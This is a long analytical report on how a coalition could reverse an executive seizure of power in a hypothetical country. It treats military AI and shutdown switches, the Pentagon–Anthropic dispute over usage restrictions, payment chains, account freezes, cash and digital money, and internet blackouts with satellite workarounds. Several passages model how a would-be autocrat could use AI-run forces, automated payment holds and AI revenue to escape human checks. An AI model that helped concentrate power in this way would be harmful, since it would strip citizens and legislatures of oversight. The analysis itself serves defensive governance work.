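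A shutdown switch for military machines would be worth more than several battalions in the first hours of a seizure of power if the speaker of parliament held it. But a president who held it could disable any machines still under parliament's control, and a foreign enemy who stole the codes could switch off the country's defences. It would probably be sensible to give the switch to a panel again, with a lower threshold for stopping machines near parliament than for stopping those on the border.

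The switch would also become less useful over time, because a president who holds the depots can have technicians open the machines and bypass it, a few hundred at a time. So the people authorized to use the switch need to be able to reach one another on the first night, and they should rehearse.

### When a supplier refuses

Buying from several suppliers protects an army against one disloyal company, as long as the companies do not all use the same AI. But it also makes a supplier's refusal to take part in something it considers wrong less effective, because the army can buy from another company. Google built software for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which searched drone footage for militants' hideouts. The Nation (2026) recounts that after thousands of employees protested, Google ended its contract, and the general in charge gave the work to Palantir.

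The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested in court an AI supplier's refusal to allow some military uses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Fox News' *Pentagon's AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*. The American Bazaar reports that the government signed a deal with OpenAI the same day.

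Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that military contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. The government had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the wider federal ban and then ruled in August that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. Her ruling remains in force. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in the spring to suspend the Pentagon's own ban and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but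 thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

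Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. They also warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get it blacklisted, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

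The dispute is about war and surveillance, and nobody in it is accused of planning a coup. It is relevant to coups because a restriction trained into a model, like a soldier's conscience, might still work after a controller had replaced every officer. If the September ruling stands, an American government can exclude a supplier because of such a restriction, and companies that want military contracts will have less reason to build one in.

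The Pentagon also has a serious argument that no private company should have a veto over national defence. A former Pentagon insider makes it in the Fox News article, although he wants a human in every decision to kill. An executive who could make an army's AI refuse lawful orders would have much the same power that Forethought fears someone could gain through secret loyalties. A restriction is safer if the legislature writes it, the contract discloses it and several outside groups test it.

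Theo Lipsky, an American army officer who teaches at West Point, makes a similar proposal in War on the Rocks. According to a summary by Lebanon24, he thinks military AI creates a double problem, because the armed forces must obey the constitutional order and the AI must pursue human aims. He compares the US Constitution with the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, and argues that Anthropic's document relies heavily on values and lacks the Constitution's strict rules about who may decide what. That gap would matter in a coup, because even a well-meaning AI would need rules for determining whose orders are valid.

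Lipsky suggests that the Pentagon could add operating instructions to existing models, or that military experts and AI companies could write a separate code and train military models on it from the start. He considers the second option more ambitious because the model would learn the military's rules during training. He also suggests that a body with a fixed end date oversee military AI, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission and a congressional committee. He recognises that civilian leaders might misuse these systems. A body that answered to Congress would guard against that better than one the president could appoint and dissolve. Lipsky does not think keeping a person in the chain of decisions is enough if that person cannot understand the system or spot its errors.

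### Counterbalancing and civil war

Counterbalancing means dividing armed force among separate organisations so that each can resist the others. Rulers who fear their own generals often do this with a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin used data covering fifty years and the security forces of 110 countries, and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But creating a new force can provoke a coup attempt, because regular officers resent the rival. A coup that meets armed resistance is also more likely to turn into a civil war.

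Sudan suffered that outcome after the period her data cover. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 their commander joined the generals who overthrew Bashir. The two forces staged another coup together in 2021, and in April 2023 they went to war with each other.

De Bruin's evidence only partly fits Estmark, because it mainly concerns rulers protecting themselves from soldiers. When the president is the one seizing power, a presidential guard works against the coalition. A counterweight would help the coalition only if it answered to somebody else, such as parliament or the provinces. Yoon's opponents had no such force, and they got through the night because his forces were slow.

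Replacing soldiers with machines could make civil war more likely. In 1920, German generals refused to fire on other troops, which at least kept the army from fighting itself. No such reluctance would keep two robot forces with opposite orders from fighting each other. If a country wants a counterweight, giving parliament a small human guard that can hold a building for a day would be safer than giving it a rival army of drones.

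### The last mile of repression

Even a controller with excellent surveillance has to act against the people she identifies. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that rulers still depend on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Surveillance can even add to the police's workload. Suppose Estmark has 2,000 resistance organisers among its 20 million people, and the president's software flags 95% of them but also 1% of everyone else. The list will contain 1,900 organisers and about 200,000 innocent people. If 1,000 police teams each visit ten addresses a day, they will need about three weeks to get through it, and they will soon notice that nearly everyone they arrest has done nothing.

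The president could set a stricter threshold so that the software flags fewer innocent people, but it would then miss more organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this dilemma and finds that China has swung between tightening and abruptly loosening its controls as a result. Better data would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to make the arrests.

Lian's argument would fail once robots could do the enforcers' work in large numbers and other machines could repair, arm and recharge them. Arresting someone is difficult for a robot, which has to get into a flat, pick out the right person, restrain her without killing her and take her to a prison that people or machines have to run. No robot in use in 2026 comes close to doing this across a whole country.

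Killing people is easier to automate than arresting them. Fox News cites Western officials who attribute 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine to drones, most of which still have human pilots. A controller willing to kill suspects instead of arresting them could therefore manage with far fewer people, and could do so much sooner. Her remaining pilots and mechanics could still refuse orders, but she would have fewer of them to watch and pay. She might also punish people without physical force, for example by freezing their accounts.

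### Which units matter most

To keep a seizure of power reversible, an army needs human officers only where their refusal or delay would stop a controller from taking and holding the capital.

| Force | What its officers could do | What machines could safely take over |
|---|---|---|
| Units within a few hours of the capital, including the ruler's guard | Refuse to surround parliament or arrest its members | Scouting and transport, under a human commander |
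| Air transport and airspace control | Keep other troops from arriving in time | Flight planning, while a person gives clearance |
| Armouries, fuel depots and repair workshops | Withhold what machines need to stay in the field | Stock records, while people hold the keys |
| Police and prisons | Decline to arrest or detain people | Paperwork |
| Missile defence, mine clearance and sea patrol | Do little to affect a seizure | Most of the work |

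Forethought warns that, for the last row, what a machine could do matters more than what its makers intended, so a fleet of warehouse robots that somebody could arm within a week belongs under the same rules as a military fleet. The same applies to a factory that could quickly switch from making delivery drones to making weapons.

Estmark could apply this at modest cost by stationing two human battalions within a day's march of the capital, under commanders whom parliament must confirm and the president cannot dismiss alone. The battalions would be weaker than drones against a foreign army, and the general staff would object to them every year. They would need standing orders to protect parliament if anyone tried to stop it from meeting, because a commander who has to work out the law during a crisis may well delay acting.

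## Which money and payment systems must the controller not own?

Human soldiers, unlike drones, expect wages. A president who cannot dismiss a loyal commander may still be able to stop paying the commander's battalion, and most of the soldiers need that pay to cover their monthly rent.

In a reversal, the restoring coalition can deny money to the controller, who has to pay guards, fuel suppliers and the foreign companies that service her machines. The coalition also has to pay its own side, including strikers, officials who have walked out and units that have stopped taking her orders. One refusal can be enough to deny the controller money, as when the Reichsbank refused to give Kapp funds in 1920. Paying the coalition's side is harder, because the money has to get through every office between the treasury and a soldier's bank account.

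### From the treasury to a soldier's account

*Opinion and Order*, by the US federal judge Vargas (2025), gives a detailed public description of such a chain. One Treasury bureau handles 87.8% of the US government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. If Estmark's system worked similarly, an infantry sergeant's monthly pay would go through eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
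|---|---|---|
| 1. Budget | Parliament votes money for the army | Parliament |
| 2. Payment file | The defence ministry lists names, account numbers and amounts | Anyone who can edit the list |
| 3. Check | Treasury software looks for improper payments and reports them to the ministry | Anyone who can flag or hold a file |
| 4. Certification | A ministry official approves the file | That official |
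| 5. Dispatch | The treasury sends the file to the central bank | The treasury's operators |
| 6. Settlement | The central bank moves money from the government's account to the sergeant's bank | The central bank |
| 7. Credit | The bank adds the money to his account | The bank, or anyone who can order it to freeze the account |
| 8. Spending | He uses a card or a cash machine | The card network, or a power or telephone company |

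Steps 2 to 5 are inside the executive, so the president can stop the sergeant's pay at any of them. Parliament and the central bank can in principle stop the president's payments too, but she can replace people who refuse her orders, which the coalition usually cannot do.

Each extra step in a payment chain makes the payment more likely to fail. If each of eight steps independently has a 90% chance of working for the coalition, the sergeant gets paid 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A second, independent chain of the same length would raise that to 68%. A bank that handed out notes under armed guard would need only two steps and would succeed 81% of the time.

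### Myanmar's reserves in New York

On 4 February 2021, three days after Myanmar's generals seized power, someone acting in the name of the country's central bank tried to move about $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The generals had already installed a new governor and detained the deputy governor, so they controlled the central bank, but they did not control the New York Fed, which held the money.

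The New York Fed's safeguards blocked the transfer automatically, according to a Reuters investigation in VOA's *US Blocked Myanmar Junta Attempt to Empty $1 Billion NY Fed Account*. American officials then stalled for about a week, until an executive order gave them legal authority to hold the money indefinitely. The details come from anonymous sources, and the New York Fed declined to comment.

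The first block seems to have been unrelated to the coup. One source told Reuters that payments involving Myanmar needed extra scrutiny because an international body had put the country on its money-laundering "gray list" the year before. A country not on the list might have lost its reserves that day. A better safeguard would be a standing agreement that the foreign bank will not accept new signatories for, say, 30 days after an irregular change of governor.

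The freeze denied the generals the money without giving it to the elected members of parliament. A foreign bank usually waits for its own government to decide whom to recognise, and even recognition may not be enough to release the money. Two rival central bank boards claimed nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold held at the Bank of England. Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, and in 2021 its Supreme Court held that the courts had to accept that recognition. But the opposition dissolved his interim government at the end of 2022 without having received the gold.

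Foreign governments also change their policies. The Straits Times' *US lifts sanctions on daughter of Myanmar military-linked businessman* reports that in October 2026 the United States opened talks with Myanmar's military-installed government, reversing its policy of isolating the generals. Washington could release the reserves by executive order, which is how it froze them.

### Canada's account freezes

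For about three weeks in early 2022, people protesting COVID-19 restrictions and the Canadian government filled central Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. The government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day, it ordered banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding sites to stop serving anyone who directly or indirectly took part in the banned protests.

The police sent names to the banks, which compared them with their records and froze the accounts. Isabelle Jacques, a senior official in Canada's finance department, told a parliamentary committee that the freezes had affected about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth roughly C$8 million. The police counted at least 257 accounts. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures*, the order could also reach joint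 accounts, and one investment company felt obliged to freeze retirement savings that it thought unlikely to fund anything illegal.

Canada has many banks and credit unions, but a single order bound all of them. It was also unclear who was responsible for a mistake. The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) states that the banks had to decide which accounts to freeze, while the banks told the committee that they relied on the names the police gave them and found police information very hard to dispute. A bank manager in Estmark who received the speaker's name from the president's police would be in much the same position.

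An elected government gave this order, the House of Commons approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151, and the banks had released every account by 24 February. The first court ruling against the government did not come until January 2024, although a public inquiry had found the year before that the emergency met the legal standard. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) confirmed that the declaration was unlawful and held that making banks disclose what property customers held, without a warrant, breached the right against unreasonable searches. In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to the CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued. Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* reports the government's argument that the lower courts judged its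 decision with hindsight.

A coalition could not wait 23 months for a first ruling. A more helpful law would end a freeze after three days unless a judge renewed it, and would let the bank keep paying wages and rent from the frozen account in the meantime. A controller could repeal that law, but bankers who wanted to delay would at least have a rule to cite.

### Access to the US Treasury's payment systems

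In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and cut waste. The Treasury gave an engineer on its DOGE team access to its payment systems. He was supposed only to read the data, but an administrator misunderstood the request and also let him create, change and delete records in the system that agencies use to certify payments. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that he had this extra access for about a day and changed nothing.

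The auditors tested 14 security controls and found only five fully in place. The engineer had not signed the security rules or finished his training, and he sent unencrypted payment information to another agency without approval. The Treasury's own inspector general was milder in its June 2026 report, *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate*, though the full title also includes the words "weaknesses and deficiencies".

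The team's work on screening foreign aid payments is more relevant to a power grab than the mistaken access, which got more attention. Trump had ordered a review of foreign aid, and from 31 January Treasury staff searched incoming payment files by hand for four account codes that the order might cover. They copied these files for the State Department to review. The engineer then helped automate the search. On 7 February the State Department cleared four files, and the Treasury paid them the same day. On 10 February the State Department asked the Treasury not to process another file.

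Judge Vargas heard a lawsuit by 19 states over the DOGE team's access to Treasury payment systems. On 21 February she barred the team from systems that held personal or confidential financial data, because the states had shown a risk to their bank details. She declined to forbid the Treasury from building a process to halt payments, because that ban would have gone well beyond the harm the states had shown. She later modified the injunction, and the government appealed in July, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*.

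The government said it wanted to find fraud and carry out the president's orders, and any treasury needs a way to stop improper payments. The states had also alleged that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system, but the government produced evidence against this. Still, replacing a manual search with a program removes the clerks who could ask why they are looking for a particular account. If Estmark's president could add the northern port's account codes to such a program, she could stop the infantry's pay without asking anyone at the central bank.

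Estmark could require two people to approve any new rule for holding payments, one of them from an audit office that answers to parliament. The treasury could also publish the number of payments it holds each day. This would show soldiers and suppliers that their missing money was not a computer fault, though it would not stop a determined president.

### Which kinds of money could the coalition use?

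| Kind of money | Who can freeze or stop it | Does it work without power or internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at an independent central bank | The governor, or whoever replaces the governor | No |
| Reserves held abroad | The foreign bank and its government | No, but an outage in Estmark would not affect the foreign bank |
| Several payment networks | Each operator, or a government with power over all of them | Mostly no, though some cards work offline |
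| Cash | Nobody remotely, once people hold it, unless the state cancels the notes | Yes |
| Central-bank digital currency | The central bank, or the firms that manage accounts for it | Only if its designers included an offline form, and while batteries last |
| Stablecoins | The company that issues them, sometimes on a government's orders | No |

An independent central bank can deny a controller money for as long as its independent officials keep their jobs. Myanmar's generals replaced the central bank governor as soon as they seized power in 2021. It would help to require several officials, some of them based outside the capital, to approve large transfers, and to have parliament choose their successors.

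Having several payment networks helps less than it seems to, because banks usually settle what they owe one another through accounts at the central bank. If the president locked the regional bank's account there, its customers could still pay each other, but not customers of other banks. To restore those payments, the regional bank would need a direct arrangement with another bank, preferably one in a neighbouring country, in which the two recorded what they owed each other and settled later. The networks could also fail together if they relied on the same cloud provider.

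Cash avoids most of this. To pay 20,000 soldiers and officials 2,000 crowns a month each, the speaker would need 40 million crowns a month. In 50-crown notes weighing about a gram each, that is 800 kilograms, which would fit in a van. But if the regional bank had 120 million crowns in its vaults and anxious customers withdrew 10 million a week, the withdrawals and the payroll together would empty the vaults in just over six weeks. The cash could last longer if shopkeepers trusted the bank enough to deposit their takings.

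European central banks have recently become keener on cash as a backup. *Keep Calm and Carry Cash* (2025), a European Central Bank article by Faella and Zamora-Pérez, examines the use of cash in several crises, including the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Card spending in Spanish shops fell by about 40% that day. Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities now advise people to keep roughly €70 to €100 in cash at home per household member. That amount is meant for an emergency of about three days, so it would not support a striker for a month.

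A controller can also attack cash, but the public would notice. In November 2016 India cancelled notes that made up 86% of its currency by value, with a few hours' warning. This caused long queues and shortages, so a president whose own guards held the old notes might hesitate to do the same. Printing is another weak point. A German company that supplied Myanmar's state banknote printer stopped deliveries in March 2021, which hurt the generals but could equally have hurt their opponents. Because supplies can be cut off in this way, notes already stored in provincial vaults are safer than a contract to print more.

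Offline cards are a partial substitute. Sweden's central bank set a target of 1 July 2026 for people to be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during outages of up to a week. The shop's terminal checks the card's chip, stores the purchase and sends it to the bank once the connection returns. A freeze cannot stop the purchase at the time, but the shopkeeper may find out a week later that the bank will not pay. Shops in Estmark would soon refuse offline cards unless somebody guaranteed the losses.

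A central-bank digital currency is electronic money that people hold as a direct claim on the central bank. Its online form could be the worst option for a coalition, because whoever captured the central bank might be able to freeze any citizen's money without involving a commercial bank. The planned digital euro would also have an offline form, which would pass money directly between two devices, with only the payer and recipient knowing the details. The devices would need special chips to stop people from copying the money. A card holding a few hundred crowns would help a family, but the coalition couldn't fund a brigade this way. People would also have to load the money before an outage, and the president could block further loading.

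Stablecoins are digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars. Myanmar's rival government adopted the largest, Tether, for its fundraising in December 2021 because the generals had no power to close its accounts. But Tether's issuer can freeze tokens, and a 2025 US law requires regulated issuers to be able to freeze theirs when lawfully ordered to. Stablecoins would therefore be much more useful to Estmark's speaker than to a coalition facing a controller in Washington.

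Bitcoin has no issuer that a government could give orders to. In Canada, the police listed 170 Bitcoin addresses linked to a campaign that had raised 20.7 bitcoin, and trading platforms blocked payments to the addresses they recognised. One platform told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance that it could not freeze Bitcoin that people held in their own wallets. But the coalition's soldiers would need to exchange their Bitcoin for ordinary money to buy groceries, and a president could order every exchange in the country to refuse them.

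No single kind of money works well both for denying the controller funds and for paying people. Reserves abroad are useful mainly for the first, because they are large and her soldiers can't reach them. For paying people, Estmark would do better with a few months of wages in provincial vaults, an agreement between the regional bank and a bank across the border, and stablecoins for larger purchases abroad.

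### Would a state funded by AI still need taxpayers?

Withholding money can restrain the controller only if she depends on the people who provide it. AI revenue could end that dependence, a worry that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the resource curse.

Much of the evidence for the resource curse comes from oil. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

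In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries more authoritarian. They argued that many oil states had weak or authoritarian governments before anyone found the oil, so differences between them and other countries could predate it. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to have this effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken over oil that foreign companies used to control.

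If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters more than where it comes from. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its oil fund invests only abroad, and parliament must approve what the government takes from it. An AI company with many shareholders, paying taxes that parliament controls, would be much less useful to a controller than one whose profits went straight to the president's office.

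Taxpayers can lose their leverage before AI revenue replaces all taxes, because a controller can let schools and hospitals decay. Suppose Estmark collects 40 billion crowns a year in taxes, and the president needs 12 billion for her forces, data centres and essential ministries. People would have to withhold more than 70% of their taxes to bring her below that. If AI also brought in 8 billion, they would have to withhold more than 90%. If AI brought in 12 billion, even a complete tax strike would not be enough, although AI revenue would be less than a third of the old tax revenue.

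Tax strikes are difficult because employers usually deduct income tax before paying workers. Personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries, so a government that automated most jobs would lose much of its tax base. If the AI company earned its money mainly from the president's ministries, taxing it would mostly return money her government had already spent, although she would save on wages.

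AI revenue could be easier to cut off than oil revenue. An oil exporter can usually find another buyer, whereas an AI company depends on customers who can cancel and on suppliers of new chips. If most of those customers were abroad, their governments could order them to pay into a blocked account. The coalition would then need to persuade a few finance ministries instead of millions of taxpayers. That might be quicker, but it would leave Estmark's citizens with little say.

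Withholding wages from the president's staff would also become less effective as machines replaced them, since machines need electricity and spare parts but not pay. The speaker's soldiers and engineers would still need to eat, so cash in a provincial vault would remain useful to the speaker even after a tax strike or an empty treasury no longer threatened the president.

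## Which communications would still work against the controller?

Cash in a provincial vault is useful to the speaker only if his soldiers hear where to collect it. Even then, they may leave it there if they think the president has already won, because taking the speaker's money would expose them to arrest. People therefore need communications both to receive instructions and to judge what everyone else is likely to do.

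Those expectations matter because resisting alone is much more dangerous than resisting with others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person joins a risky action once enough others have joined. Suppose ten commanders outside Estmark's capital all oppose the president. One will resist on his own, another once he knows of one other, a third once he knows of two, and so on. If news travels freely, all ten will resist. But if the president cuts off the first commander's phone and radio, the other nine will obey her even though they still oppose her.

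Plotters need to look like winners from the start, which the Moscow plotters of 1991 failed to do. A public broadcast would help the coalition against the controller more than private calls to ten commanders, because each commander who hears the broadcast knows that the other nine could hear it too.

### Algiers and Turkey

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers with a regiment of paratroopers. They took the radio station and announced that the army controlled Algeria, but they had no control over the transmitters in France. Two days later President Charles de Gaulle used those transmitters to broadcast an order forbidding every soldier to obey the generals. Conscripts across Algeria heard it on battery-powered transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating with officers who had joined the revolt. The revolt had collapsed by 26 April,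 though the broadcast was not the only reason, since several senior commanders had already declined to join.

On 15 July 2016 part of Turkey's army blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul, and soldiers made a newsreader at the state broadcaster declare that the army had taken power. Shortly afterwards President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared by video call on a private channel, CNN Türk. The presenter held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to go out to the squares and airports. Soldiers did not enter the channel's studios until hours later. Mosques repeated his appeal over their loudspeakers, crowds confronted the soldiers, and the coup had failed by morning. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

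Turkey is a worse guide to Estmark than it seems, because Erdoğan was the sitting president and the telecoms regulator and mobile operators still answered to his government. He later used emergency powers to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. In an executive coup, the president seizing power has these advantages, so the speaker would have to make his appeal over networks that the president can switch off.

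### How a government cuts a country off

Iran did this on 8 January 2026, as anti-government protests spread. The Supreme National Security Council ordered the state company that runs the country's main international gateway to disconnect it, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) by Filterwatch, a project that tracks Iranian internet controls. The government controls all the major operators in some way, so the order met little resistance. One mobile operator's chief executive lost his job, but insiders told Filterwatch that he had objected only to the technical method.

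A gateway can block traffic in two ways. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a government can make its networks withdraw those announcements, leaving the rest of the internet with no route to them. Iran partly did this in 2019. A government can also leave the announcements in place and have the gateway silently discard the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iran mostly used this second method in 2022 and 2026. Between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed on the global routing map, so anyone watching only that map would have missed the blackout.

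The shutdown took about seven hours. Just before 3:30 p.m. in Tehran, the gateway company withdrew nearly all routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system, which carries little of Iran's traffic. That evening total traffic fell by almost 90% in half an hour, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, and reached effectively zero at 10:15 p.m. The authorities also cut off text messages, mobile calls and landlines. Engineers who knew what the IPv6 withdrawal meant could have used the afternoon to warn people.

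Text messages returned after about a week. The government then allowed only approved services, such as Google Search. Broader service came back on 26 and 27 January, though traffic was still at 59% of its old level in mid-February. Officials and loyal media had privileged "white" SIM cards, and some kept posting on foreign platforms during the blackout.

An approved list would suit Estmark's president because she could keep her tax agents and banks connected while the speaker's staff were offline. Iran's first blackout cost the economy an estimated 5 trillion tomans a day, which was one reason for the partial reopening. But a government under enough pressure can bear such costs for a long time. During the war with the United States and Israel, Iran imposed a second shutdown that lasted 86 days.

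Even outsiders can struggle to tell when service returns. After both shutdowns, equipment at Iran's gateway answered scans for addresses that had no computer behind them. A widely used count showed 3.6 times as many Iranian hosts as before the first blackout, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute most of the increase to these false replies. A foreign government deciding whether the speaker could receive its messages would need to check more than one source.

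Internet shutdowns are common. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report from the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95. The total includes nationwide blackouts as well as 94 cases in which a government or armed group blocked particular platforms, so it is a poor measure of how often whole countries lose internet access.

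Cutting communications can also backfire. When Egypt's government shut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, people went outside to find out what was happening, and the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues this helped spread the protests. A blackout is a public signal, since everyone notices it at the same time. People in one Myanmar township learned to treat losing phone service as a warning of an air strike, and ran to their shelters.

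### How well did satellite terminals work in Iran?

VPNs and similar tools could not get round a gateway that let almost nothing through, so Iranians turned to Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), civil rights groups had helped smuggle in about 50,000 terminals since 2022. That is roughly one for every 1,800 people. SpaceX made the service free to Iranians during the blackout.

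The government jammed Starlink's signals, but reports differ on how well this worked. According to CircleID, Amir Rashidi, a specialist on Iranian censorship, said that the share of disrupted Starlink traffic rose from about 30% to over 80% in one evening. Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* gives losses of 10% to 40%, mostly in Tehran, with some neighbourhoods unaffected. In Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*, a Ukrainian specialist who wrote a manual for military Starlink users objects that journalists applied Rashidi's worst local figure to the whole country. He cites Iranian activists who said that losses in Tehran fell from about 35% to 10% after they worked with Starlink's engineers. He is plainly an enthusiast for the system, but his objection is consistent with Rashidi's own reference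 to "some areas". Almost all these figures come from users' reports, because the usual monitoring tools cannot detect satellite connections.

A terminal can still get messages through when 80% of packets are lost, because it can keep resending them. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, a message short enough to fit in one packet has an 89% chance of arriving within ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and a nearly 99% chance within twenty. Jamming comes in bursts, so real messages would sometimes take much longer. Video calls would fail, but the speaker could still send a paragraph of orders.

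Arrest was probably a bigger danger to users than jamming. Euronews (2026) reports that importing more than ten satellite devices into Iran can bring up to ten years in prison, and Iranian law may allow the death penalty for using a terminal against the state. Governments elsewhere have also mostly attacked satellite internet on the ground. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024, and most involved confiscation, arrests, bans or sudden fees. In Myanmar, resistance forces imposed some of the shutdowns to stop leaks to the junta.

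A decentralised messaging app that ran on servers inside Iran may have connected more people than satellites did. Filterwatch estimates that the app served hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps millions, while Starlink terminals served thousands. Filterwatch wants donors to fund such tools, so it has an interest in a high estimate. It also reports that the authorities shut down the domestic network, so parts of that network must have stayed up or come back early for the app to work. If the estimate is even roughly right, Estmark's universities and town halls could do a lot of good by setting up such servers in advance.

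### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Range | Capacity | How easily the president could find it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre cable across a border | Worldwide, if the neighbour's own links work | A whole city's traffic | Easily, since operators and regulators know the routes | Whoever controls either end, or anyone with a digger |
| Satellite internet | Nearly worldwide | Video for dozens of people per terminal | Fairly easily, because the dish is visible and transmits | The satellite's owner, or a government with power over the owner; jammers nearby |
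| Broadcast radio from abroad | Hundreds of kilometres on medium wave, thousands on shortwave | One programme for any number of listeners, with no replies | Listeners are very hard to find | The broadcaster or its government; jammers |
| Amateur radio | Tens of kilometres with handheld sets, thousands on shortwave | Speech or slow text | Easily during long transmissions | Nobody centrally, but soldiers can seize each set |
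| Phone-to-phone mesh | Tens of metres per hop | Short texts | From nearby | Nobody centrally; jammers nearby |

A country can own two cables and still lack two independent routes. In Iran, a research institute runs a second gateway separately from the state company, but its users still faced state censorship. A cable into a neighbouring country can also fail for reasons unrelated to Estmark. In October 2025, the Central African Republic lost service for most of a day because its connection runs through Cameroon, where a disputed vote count was under way and someone had apparently tampered with a submarine cable.

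In a mesh, phones pass messages to one another over Bluetooth without any other network. More than 72,000 people downloaded one such app, Noghteha, between 8 and 10 January, which is far too few to cover a city. If each phone reaches 30 metres and users are scattered at random, a message can cross a large area only when each phone has an average of about 4.5 others in range, which takes roughly 1,600 users per square kilometre. Even if every download had been in Tehran, which covers about 730 square kilometres, there would have been only about 100 users per square kilometre. A mesh can still work inside a dense crowd, and people can carry stored messages across town. Aceto and colleagues warn that researchers found serious security flaws in Bitchat, the app Noghteha is based on, and that nobody has independently audited either app.

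Foreign radio worked in 1961 because transmitters and receivers were everywhere. Many broadcasters have since closed their medium-wave and shortwave services, and few young people own a radio. The decline is cheap to reverse, at least for a crisis. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BBC began broadcasting there on shortwave for four hours a day. Estmark could pay a neighbouring country to keep one old transmitter working, and agree beforehand that it would carry an appeal from the speaker of parliament. Replies would need another channel. Amateur radio operators could carry them well, since many already practise for floods and storms.

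### One owner of the sky

Starlink moves control of a connection from the state to SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have used that control in several conflicts.

SpaceX switched on Starlink service in Ukraine within hours of a minister's request in February 2022. That September, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson the same month in 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In October 2025, the company disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Three months later, it gave Iranians free access.

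Many people would defend most of these decisions, but no court or parliament made any of them. SpaceX also gives in to pressure from governments. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block Musk's social network, X, and froze Starlink's bank accounts to cover X's fines. Starlink said it would not comply with the blocking order while its accounts were frozen, but it complied within days.

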